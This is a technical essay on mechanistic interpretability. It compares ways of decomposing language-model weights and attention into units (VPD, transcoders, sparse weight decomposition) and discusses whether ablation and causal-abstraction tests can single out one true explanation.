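The output must stay the same when we remove any subset of the unimportant subcomponents, which is much harder to satisfy than requiring this only when we remove all of them at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone shifts it by 3, so both count as important under the stricter requirement.

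The easier test would also allow a useless decomposition. We could invent a separate set of weights for each training text, fitted to give the right output there, and declare it important only on that text. This would reproduce every output, but only as a lookup table. It fails the stricter test, which requires the output to stay correct when we also switch on the weights invented for other texts.

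Training applies this demand by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength between 0 and 1, depending on $r_c$. The training loss measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

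The group's earlier method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, drew each $r_c$ at random, which can miss serious failures. Suppose there are 1,000 unimportant subcomponents, half of which each add 0.01 to a logit and half of which each subtract 0.01. Under random masks their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.09. If we keep every subcomponent that adds and remove every one that subtracts, the error is 5.

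The 2026 method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps the random masks but gives equal weight to masks that a second optimiser has tuned to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. When the researchers trained without this optimiser, they could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

But requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, those 1,000 tiny contributions may be ordinary interference that cancels out in practice. A search with enough freedom would add them up into a large error, and we would have to call all 1,000 important. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore make the search use the same $r_c$ for every text in a batch, so it finds only flaws that recur across texts.

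### Three pieces of a two-dimensional matrix

A small example shows how such a decomposition differs from one into singular vectors. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be features of length one in a plane, 120° apart, with exactly one present at a time. The matrix passes its input on unchanged, and a later layer detects feature $k$ by checking whether $f_k \cdot y$ exceeds ½, where $y$ is the output. The matrix is

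$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top + f_3 f_3^\top\right)$$

The singular value decomposition gives two perpendicular pieces. Both singular values are 1, so any perpendicular pair is valid. If one piece lies along $f_1$, the other has to represent both $f_2$ and $f_3$, with values of 0.87 and −0.87.

The sum on the right has three pieces, although the matrix has rank two, and they aren't perpendicular. Suppose $f_1$ is present. We keep the first piece and give the others any masks $m_2$ and $m_3$. Then

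$$f_1 \cdot y = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{6}(m_2 + m_3), \qquad f_2 \cdot y = -\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}m_2 + \tfrac{1}{6}m_3$$

and $f_3 \cdot y$ follows by swapping the two masks. The first expression is always at least ⅔ and the others are always negative, so the later layer detects feature 1 whatever the masks are. Each of the three pieces matters for exactly one feature. The penalty on frequent use favours this decomposition over the two singular pieces, one of which matters for two features.

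The result depends on what the later layer does, whereas singular vectors depend only on the matrix. If that layer used the exact length of $y$, removing the second and third pieces would shorten the output from 1 to ⅔, and all three pieces would count as important.

VPD uses this freedom less in attention than the example might suggest. The researchers decomposed a model whose query and key matrices are 768 × 768, but they used only 512 subcomponents for each matrix.

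### Decomposing a small language model

That model has four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. The researchers trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. On average, 205 had nonzero importance at each position.

The original model's loss is 2.71. Using all the subcomponents without the remainder gives a loss of 2.72, so they nearly sum to the original weights. Using only the subcomponents of nonzero importance raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. These subcomponents therefore leave out much of what the model learned later.

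In attention, this choice of unit differs most from using heads. The model stacks the query matrices of all six heads into one matrix, so a subcomponent's writing direction has a slice for each head. Layer 1, the second of four, uses 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents. No query or key subcomponent is confined to one head. The researchers treat this as weak evidence of computation across heads, because a nonzero slice may not do anything useful.

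Let $u_c^h$ be the slice for head $h$, and let $R_\Delta$ be the rotation that rotary encoding applies at a distance of $\Delta$. Before scaling, the attention score is

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\Big[(u_c^h)^\top R_\Delta\, u_{c'}^h\Big]\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. The subcomponents in use in layer 1 form only 720 pairs per head, compared with the 604 million feature pairs that Friedman and colleagues had to narrow down for each head of GPT-2 small.

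The researchers measure these interactions in two ways. *Static interaction strength* starts from the number in square brackets, which depends only on the weights and the distance. They scale it by the lengths of the two reading directions and give it the sign that the readings usually have when the subcomponents matter. This measure indicates which pairs could attract attention, and at what distance. *Data-dependent interaction strength* is the whole term for two positions in a particular text. These terms add up to the score, so a researcher can remove one pair and recalculate the attention pattern.

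One head in layer 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others attend to it less strongly. Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 interact most strongly at short distances in several heads. Subcomponent 316 matters on 96.7% of tokens and subcomponent 329 on 99.8%, so they behave almost like constants in the query and key. With rotary encoding, such a pair is enough to make a head favour recent tokens.

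Ablating query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating other query subcomponents made no visible difference. Ablating 316 removes all of its interactions, so removing only its interaction with subcomponent 329 is a more specific test. This eliminated attention to recent tokens in the heads that had shown it.

The heads seem to copy different information. Their OV matrices read from directions that overlap about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. One pair of subcomponents may therefore determine where several heads attend, while each head copies something different.

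**Syntax boundaries.** The same query subcomponent also interacts with key subcomponent 119, which is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". Subcomponent 119 matters on 16% of tokens. The interaction is strongest at longer distances. Some heads attend to boundaries a few tokens back, while one can attend much further back. Knowing the last boundary could help a model close a bracket or continue a list, but the researchers inferred this use and did not trace it. Their evidence for the boundary pair comes from interaction strengths and attention patterns on example texts, with no ablation like the one for previous tokens.

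Each of these two behaviours spans several heads, and some heads take part in both. This meets both of Jermyn and colleagues' conditions for attention superposition. The Goodfire researchers don't claim to have found it, because they reserve the term for layers that perform more computations than they have heads.

Query subcomponent 308 is active on forms of "be" and on other linking verbs, such as "seems" and "remain", but it usually has no causal importance in "she is" or "they are". It tends to matter only after "it", "there" or "here", because it interacts most strongly with key subcomponent 218, which is active on "it", and key subcomponent 485, which is active mainly on "there". When neither key is active in the text, the query subcomponent hardly changes the attention pattern, so its causal importance depends on another subcomponent at another position.

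The resulting detector is crude and can attend from a verb to an "it" in an earlier, unrelated sentence. It is less spread out across heads than the other two behaviours, with most of the interaction in one head and a little in a second. The two key subcomponents tend to occur with many of the same value subcomponents, but the researchers haven't worked out how later layers use the information those value subcomponents carry.

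None of the three cases is induction, the behaviour the Aunt Sally prompt requires. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition had earlier recovered induction heads, but only in a transformer trained on a toy version of the task.

### How it compares with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, the researchers replaced all four of the model's MLP layers at once. At equal numbers of active units, VPD increased the loss less than ordinary or cross-layer transcoders did, under three ways of counting that included the total number of active parameters. But VPD was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to imitate individual layers.

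When the transcoders also trained on the final predictions, VPD's lead disappeared. One transcoder with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But the performance of these transcoders depended heavily on their training conditions. Some had trained with each layer receiving the original model's activations. When they received activations that contained the errors of earlier replacements, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setup. A transcoder can learn to correct for the errors of neighbouring transcoders, which improves the predictions but doesn't describe the original MLP.

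The researchers also claim that VPD avoids feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. They trained versions with half, twice and four times the original number of available subcomponents. The number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every feature they were given. This is consistent with the purpose of the masks, because if VPD split one mechanism into narrow copies, switching on the supposedly unimportant copies would make the output too large.

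A second test is less convincing. It measured the share of units in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a large one, where two units matched if their writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. The share was 57% for transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But two VPD runs that differ only in their random start have an average best match of 0.48, which is below the threshold. VPD's share may therefore be low because most subcomponents have no match at all. The flat count is better evidence against splitting, though it comes from MLP comparisons and doesn't directly test attention.

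### Two cheaper variants

VPD takes a lot of compute. Based on the dimensions in the paper, the network that assigns causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it describes. Training the decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as training the model did, and every step included several rounds of adversarial search. Two later methods use less compute by giving up some of the four demands.

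*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) pairs each subcomponent with one feature of a sparse dictionary for the residual stream. The subcomponent is active exactly when its feature is. The dictionary is trained to reconstruct the residual stream, and the active subcomponents are trained to reconstruct the matrix's output. This gives each matrix a direct training signal, so there is no need to backpropagate errors from the model's final predictions. The method also drops the random and adversarial ablations, and the requirement that the subcomponents sum to the weights.

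The method decomposed one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To check whether the texts that activated a subcomponent had something in common, a language model tried to pick out an intruder among five examples. For the Qwen matrix, it succeeded 57% of the time with the method's subcomponents and 22% with VPD's, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Cao and colleagues ran the VPD decompositions themselves, and their settings may not have suited it. They used 24,576 subcomponents for the GPT-2 matrix, while the Goodfire team used 3,072 for a matrix of the same shape and advises against using far more than needed.

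They also decomposed all of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices and examined the indirect-object circuit. In induction head 5.5, a query subcomponent active on names interacts with a key subcomponent active on tokens that follow names. Removing the pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. In head 8.6, removing another pair from the weights suppressed the attention that lets this S-inhibition head pass on information about the repeated name. These experiments directly test weight-level units for known behaviours, but the units are coarse. A unit for "follows a name" doesn't distinguish the token after "John" from the token after "Mary", a distinction that induction requires.

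Dropping the requirement that subcomponents sum to the original weights weakens the case for decomposing weights. The active subcomponents then only have to imitate the matrix's output, much as a transcoder imitates an MLP. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation. The subcomponents may also inherit faults, such as absorption, from the dictionary that switches them on and off.

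Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, remove the switching network altogether. They approximate each matrix as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. Each unit then reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. Fitting minimises

$$\text{average of } \lVert hW - hAB \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

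over a small sample of the matrix's inputs $h$, which are row vectors here. If no sample is available, the method can fit the weights directly.

This method reached the same loss as transcoders and VPD with less than 1% of the data, and it worked on single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. On tasks such as indirect-object identification, its circuits reached the same performance targets with fewer active connections. The errors of separate matrices add up, so Yan and colleagues had to fine-tune the nonzero entries to replace all the matrices of GPT-2 small at once. They report that the original VPD didn't match the model closely enough to be included in their circuit comparison.

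Sparse connections are a questionable way to identify mechanisms in attention. Because the residual stream has no fixed axes, rotating it could turn a unit with a few connections into one with hundreds without changing what the model does.

### Does ablation identify mechanisms?

The Goodfire researchers give an example of how much the choice of ablation matters. Given "The princess lost", their model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They searched twice for the subcomponents behind this prediction, once with adversarial masks and once by leaving out the unimportant subcomponents. The table gives the probability of "her" with the subcomponents from each search.

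| Subcomponents on the list | Others left out | Others at random strengths | Others at adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six give a simple explanation. One path carries "female" from "princess" to the next position through attention in the last layer, and another detects that a pronoun may follow "lost". The six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But they do better than the full model, because leaving out everything else removes the computations that favour other words. The researchers conclude that the six are sufficient for the answer but far from a full account of it. They traced only the main paths among the 150.

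One could object that the adversarial masks create states the model never enters, since every subcomponent in the real model is always at full strength. The researchers reply that if one set of subcomponents explains one text and a second set explains another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. That can fail if the supposedly unimportant subcomponents interfere. This is a good reason to test combinations that researchers might use, but it doesn't determine how hard to search for combinations that fail.

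The answer matters because VPD withstands only a weak adversarial search. After 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, the masked model's KL divergence from the original averages 0.83. After 160 steps it is 25, and the predictions bear almost no relation to the original's. The researchers think a better decomposition could be considerably more robust, but they have no principled threshold for robustness.

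The researchers also tested their description of one MLP subcomponent by editing it. The subcomponent is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", and they changed its writing direction to promote "o" so that the model would write surprised faces. The edit worked, which supports their description. However, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they picked a task with a few subcomponents apparently devoted to it.

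The decompositions also vary from run to run. The average cosine similarity between a subcomponent in one run and its best match in another is only 0.28 when the comparison covers both what the subcomponents read and what they write. The researchers suspect that a network may have many decompositions that are equally faithful to its mechanisms. If they are right, a set of subcomponents could pass every ablation test without being the only correct way to divide the weights.

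## How the choice of units decides what counts as an explanation

If several decompositions of the same weights can pass the same tests, the tests don't tell us which one explains the model. Dictionaries and replacement layers have the same problem. We can state it as an argument:

1. An explanation names parts of the model and states how they produce a behaviour.
2. Several decompositions reproduce the same layer about equally well.
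3. These decompositions name different parts and different causes.
4. Therefore, reproducing the layer isn't enough to show that a decomposition gives the right explanation.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one theory. Each of the three premises is open to challenge.

### Must an explanation name parts?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability by four properties of the explanations researchers seek. These explanations concern the network itself and not the wider system around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace causes step by step, and could be proved wrong by an experiment.

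Other kinds of explanation don't require dividing the model into parts. For example, "Haiku writes 'Sally' because names often recur in its training text" is a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't identify anything inside the model or any intervention that would stop the model from writing "Sally". The argument therefore applies only to people who want a mechanism.

### How many explanations fit one network?

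Real attention layers only loosely support the second premise, because no decomposition reproduces them exactly. Lorsa and VPD, for example, both leave errors. One could hope that a better method will eventually fit so well that no other matches it.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this hope on networks small enough for them to list and check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

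In one search, the researchers first looked for circuits by testing every subnetwork with all the other neurons and connections deleted. They kept the subnetworks that still computed XOR without error, then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the activity of each neuron in them. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

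The other search began with algorithms. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These formulas give the same answers but have different intermediate values. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" is 1, while "A without B" and "B without A" are both 0. The researchers looked for neurons that held an algorithm's intermediate values. To test a candidate, they replaced its activity with activity from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. Together, they fitted the network in 159 ways.

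As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. Apart from noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four, and a language model uses the same weights for a huge range of tasks. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

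There is some evidence that choosing the units doesn't determine a unique explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that a single language model can contain several circuits with almost no overlap, each of which performs the same task faithfully. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so whether a circuit is unique may depend on the prompt.

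### Different causes or different descriptions?

The third premise is the weakest, because two lists of parts can both be correct. In the Aunt Sally prompt, a layer adds 168 vectors to the final "Aunt", and we can correctly group them by head or by position. Similarly, the ten features for character counts and the curve they lie along are both correct descriptions.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Some choices of unit conflict in this sense. If we want to know what a later head responds to, the separate features "blue" and "square" are a different answer from the single feature "blue square".

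Even circuits with different parts may not be competing explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and varied the inputs used to search for circuits. The resulting circuits differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable, so the paper treats them as samples from one class and not as separate mechanisms. It leaves open whether this also holds for circuits made of features. Treating the circuits as one class makes their differences less worrying for someone who wants to know what the model does, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour would still need to find every circuit in the class.

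The conclusion therefore holds where decompositions really conflict, and it shows only that reproduction is not a sufficient test by itself. Explanations that name different causes should also predict different results when we intervene.

### Why interventions aren't enough either

Causal abstraction is a formal version of this idea. An algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. Someone has to specify which change corresponds, and this is the job of an *alignment map* $\phi$. The map converts a layer's activation $h$ to new coordinates and reserves a block of them for each variable. To intervene, we replace one block with the block from another input and convert back:

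$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h) \text{ with one block taken from } \phi(h_{\text{other}})\big)$$

The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

Researchers normally require $\phi$ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

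- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the proof works because every input has its own activation, so the map can act as a lookup table. It can assign to each activation the values the algorithm would have at that point, then convert each swapped combination of values to some activation that leads to the required output. A map built this way provides no evidence about how the network normally computes.

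Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks of different sizes. The algorithm in their language-model experiment checks whether the names in an indirect-object prompt follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. Of the Pythia models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet the nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for models that still had their random starting weights. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

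Two results make this less damaging. With linear maps, the score roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's performance during training. The nonlinear maps failed on test prompts with names that weren't in their training data, so requiring maps to work on new names would have ruled them out. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

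Nearly all the units proposed for attention are linear: heads, singular vectors, dictionary features and rank-one pieces of the weights. Linearity makes it much harder to align these units with an arbitrary algorithm, but only because researchers have assumed in advance that the parts are linear. They therefore choose the units before running the interventions that are supposed to justify that choice.

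Philosophers had a similar dispute about computers. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if we may freely match physical states to computational ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) revisits their arguments and a reply by Chalmers, who required each component of a computational state to have its own physical counterpart. The paper also considers whether stronger triviality arguments could defeat such requirements. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is one such argument, and it applies to causal abstraction with unrestricted maps.

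Strict causal abstraction is also all-or-nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this leaves no room for partly right explanations, and every current explanation of attention is only partly right.

### Induction in six units

The Aunt Sally prompt shows how much the choice of unit changes an explanation. The entries below for singular directions, Lorsa heads and subcomponents extrapolate from results on other prompts.

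| Unit | What the explanation cites | What it takes as given | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token weight | A large attention weight on "Sally" | Why the weight is large and what the heads write | Deleting words changes the output in the order of their weights |
| Head | A previous-token head and an induction head | That each head acts as a single part | Removing either head prevents the completion of any repeated pair, even of random tokens |
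| Singular direction | A few directions in the induction head's QK matrix that match "Aunt" with "preceded by 'Aunt'" | The vectors entering the head and what the head copies | Tokens with the same components along these directions attract the same attention |
| Feature pair | "Name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" and the query features they pair with | The dictionary, the errors and what the heads copy | "Uncle Bob" competes with "Aunt Sally" for attention |
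| Lorsa head | One unit that finds the token after "Aunt", reads "Sally" and writes "say Sally" | That the replacement layer attends for the same reasons as the original | Removing this unit prevents "Sally" but not "Polly" |
| Subcomponent | Pieces of the query, key, value and output matrices, often shared by several heads | The cut-off for causal importance | The model still predicts "Sally" after we remove any mixture of the other pieces |

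All six fit the original prompt, so the model's output of "Sally" can't distinguish them. A different prompt could, such as one that mentions "Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob" and later ends with "Aunt". If the heads match exact tokens, as in the textbook induction circuit, they should attend to "Sally" and largely ignore "Bob", whereas if they rely on "name of aunt/uncle" features, they should attend to both names.

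The predictions about removal are harder to test, because a backup head may take over from the one we remove.

### Three questions about one head

Some of these explanations seem to compete only because they answer different questions. We can ask why the model produced a particular output given its attention pattern, why the model had that pattern, or what a unit does on all inputs.

Direct feature attribution explains the output given the attention pattern, and it can be entirely correct without explaining why the head attended to "Sally". Much of the debate over attention weights as explanations was about whether the weights could be used to answer this kind of question at all.

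To explain the attention pattern, we need the attention scores, including those for positions that received little attention. Contributions from pairs of features or pairs of subcomponents give us these scores. But a graph of such contributions is not a working model of the computation. Goodfire's *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that we can't calculate a model's output from an attribution graph alone. The graph records how strongly one part influenced another on a particular text, but not the function that connects them. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one position, gradients will also tend to understate the effect of removing an earlier part.

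An explanation of one prompt may also fail on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on variants of the same task, using 136 pairs of variants from four tasks and three models. Circuits transferred faithfully in fewer than half of the pairs. For indirect-object identification, all three models had pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant. A model may use several mechanisms for what looks to us like one task.

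To describe how a unit behaves on all inputs, we need examples where we would expect it to act but it doesn't, such as those covered by absence rules. We also need a way to decide whether the unit was a sensible choice.

### Criteria for choosing units

Most methods favour sparse explanations, those with few active parts, which are easier to read. But the explanation with the fewest parts can be wrong, as with the "blue square" feature. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, sparsity couldn't single out one explanation either. They ask why we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one extra node.

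The description-length criterion measures the length of the whole description, not only the number of parts. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses interpretability by standards from the philosophy of science, argues that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. On this view, one angle explains the line-width head better than a table of 400 feature pairs does.

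It is hard to decide what the description should include. If a dictionary has 24,576 features and 32 are active, we need only about 350 bits to name the active ones, before recording their strengths. But the reader also needs the dictionary, and for GPT-2 small its directions alone contain about 19 million numbers. We can divide the dictionary's length among the many texts it helps explain, but including all of it in the explanation of one prompt makes that explanation look very long.

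The Goodfire team notes that SAEs shorten the description of a model's activations, while VPD shortens the description of the parameters it uses on an input. Neither directly shortens the description of the computation, which is what we want to understand. The team has no general measure of how simple a computation is.

VPD's adversarial ablation test rules out explanations that work only when we remove everything else at once. The result depends on how hard we search for ablations that break the explanation, and VPD's own decomposition fails if the search is long enough. The Goodfire team suggests requiring robustness only to ablations that someone might realistically perform. This standard is sensible, but which ablations are realistic depends on what that person wants to do with the model.

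The result also depends on how we group the parts. If we can remove two subcomponents separately, the search has more ways to cause damage than if we treat them as one unit. So we partly assume the units that the test is meant to justify. For neurons, the kind of ablation also matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activity with values from other inputs led to completely opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

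If two runs of a method on the same model give different units, at least one set seems to reflect chance. SAEs and VPD both do poorly on this test of stability. But runs can also agree because they share a bias, or legitimately differ because the model has several equally good decompositions.

Explanations of separately trained models may disagree because the models really differ. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that had learned to tell, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. At the same threshold, the smallest sufficient set of hidden units had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The paper also tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 influential heads in six language models. In one model, the smallest circuit grew from two heads to three and shrank back during the second half of training, while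 accuracy stayed the same. This can happen when a circuit is close to the threshold, so a change in circuit size needn't mean that the mechanism changed much.

Large units also make circuits more stable across examples, for reasons that have little to do with the units' quality. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent across examples, but mainly because they contained many of the same MLP blocks whatever the task. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between its examples.

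If an explanation gives us understanding, a person who has read it should be able to predict what the model will do on new text. The test needs carefully chosen prompts, since anyone can guess "Sally" without knowing anything about attention. A prompt with "Uncle Bob" would be more informative. Most of the attention studies described so far used language models in place of human readers, so we can't learn much from them about whether people can use these explanations.

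Predictions can also fail because the label is wrong, not the unit. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) discusses a feature that an automatic system had labelled as physical actions involving force or effort. The feature was active on "growing" in the *Moby-Dick* phrase "growing grim about the mouth", where that label doesn't fit. Based on the examples that activate the feature most strongly, Grindrod suggests that it responds to verbs that go with body parts, as in "his knees flexed". A reader using that label would have correctly predicted the activation on "growing". A reader may also predict a model's behaviour correctly from a false account of its mechanism.

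If editing part of a model has the expected result, that is good evidence that the part matters. The Goodfire team's edit to make emoticons look surprised worked as expected. But ordinary fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects on the surrounding text than this edit did, though it had more elsewhere. So if the aim is better editing, we may not need interpretable units.

An edit may also succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute over such *dormant pathways* between two groups that wanted different things from an explanation. Makelov and others warned that interventions can activate these pathways. Wu and others replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still allow us to predict and control the model.

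### Are there true mechanisms to find?

On the realist view, a trained network has certain mechanisms whether or not anyone has found them, and the right units are the ones that match those mechanisms. *Evaluating Explanations* presents networks as containing structures that we can understand as implicit explanations of their behaviour. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls its ideal units strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, although a footnote adds that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

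Realists can reasonably reply to the counts from XOR networks that a test passed by thousands of explanations may be too weak. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring that an explanation account for every state of the network and that anything it leaves out be justified. Gao and colleagues' nested-list circuit also favours realism, since it predicted an error that the unpruned model made, which a summary of the model's correct answers wouldn't have done.

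Redundancy is a harder problem for realists. If either of two heads can do a job alone, there may be no further fact about which head is *the* mechanism. A realist can count both as one mechanism, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does with its interchangeable circuits. But the realist then has to say which differences between circuits don't matter, and that seems to depend on what we want to explain.

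### Units for a purpose

Pragmatists accept that explanations depend on the choice of units. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict or control the model, and they don't need it to be the only one. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations involve different entities but lead to the same predictions. Physicists use whichever suits the problem. Similarly, we might use attention heads to find where information about "Sally" came from, and subcomponents to change the weights that carry it.

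Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, give one reason to expect several useful sets of units. In physics, *renormalisation* describes a system at different scales, discarding details that don't matter at each scale. They propose something similar for neural networks. A larger dictionary may split a "scientist" feature into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, which they liken to looking at the same thing at a finer resolution. Every method sets its own scale, for example through the dictionary size or the number of clusters, and its own standard of relevance. They don't expect a single correct scheme for describing how networks organise information across scales.

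The choice of units isn't entirely free, however. Greenspan and colleagues want the resolution of an explanation to match the finest distinctions the network has learned, with guarantees about how much the discarded details can affect the result. Their paper is a research agenda, so we don't yet know whether such guarantees are possible for attention.

Pragmatism has two difficulties. First, someone who checks a model for rare, dangerous behaviour needs an explanation that holds on inputs nobody has tried, and it is hard to see how an explanation could do this without being close to the real computation. Second, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* asks when an approximation can explain better than a more accurate causal account. If explanation is only about what would happen under interventions, the more accurate account should always explain better, so pragmatists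 who prefer the simpler one need another reason, such as that people can understand it.

### Meaning within the whole

Holists doubt that a feature has a meaning by itself. Grindrod defends a holist account of how language models represent meaning, in which a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. Models place words with similar meanings close together. Two models with different numbers of dimensions can still represent a word in the same way if its neighbours are the same in both.

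SAE features seem to support a rival account, in which "king" is a sum of simpler meanings such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". One might argue that if an SAE rebuilds an activation from certain features, those features must be its parts. Grindrod replies with an analogy. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, so we can rebuild one word using strips from others. The strips are real parts of the printed words, but they don't explain what the words mean.

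Grindrod then looks at actual features. The strongest feature for "growing" in the *Moby-Dick* phrase was for forms of "grow", which is hardly simpler than the word itself. A random sample from Gemma 2 2B included features for salt, roofs and air conditioning systems. When dictionaries reach tens of millions of features, the features also outnumber the words they are supposed to break down. Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on a par with words, and that both belong to the same network of similarities.

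This account requires features to be countable, but there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod answers that nothing meaningful should lie halfway between salt and air conditioning. That seems right for those two, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a direction between the features for character counts of 40 and 50 stands for 45. Grindrod does allow for some continuous meanings, such as "tall".

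The paper-strip analogy supports the conclusion that reproducing something isn't enough to identify its parts correctly. But Grindrod's thesis is about meaning, and a feature can have a definite causal role without being a basic unit of meaning. For example, an attention head may respond to a "salt" feature whether or not the meaning of "salt" breaks down into simpler meanings.

Attention is partly holistic, because a feature pair's effect on the attention pattern depends on the scores at other positions. But the amount the pair adds to its own position's score doesn't depend on those other scores, so we can study it separately.
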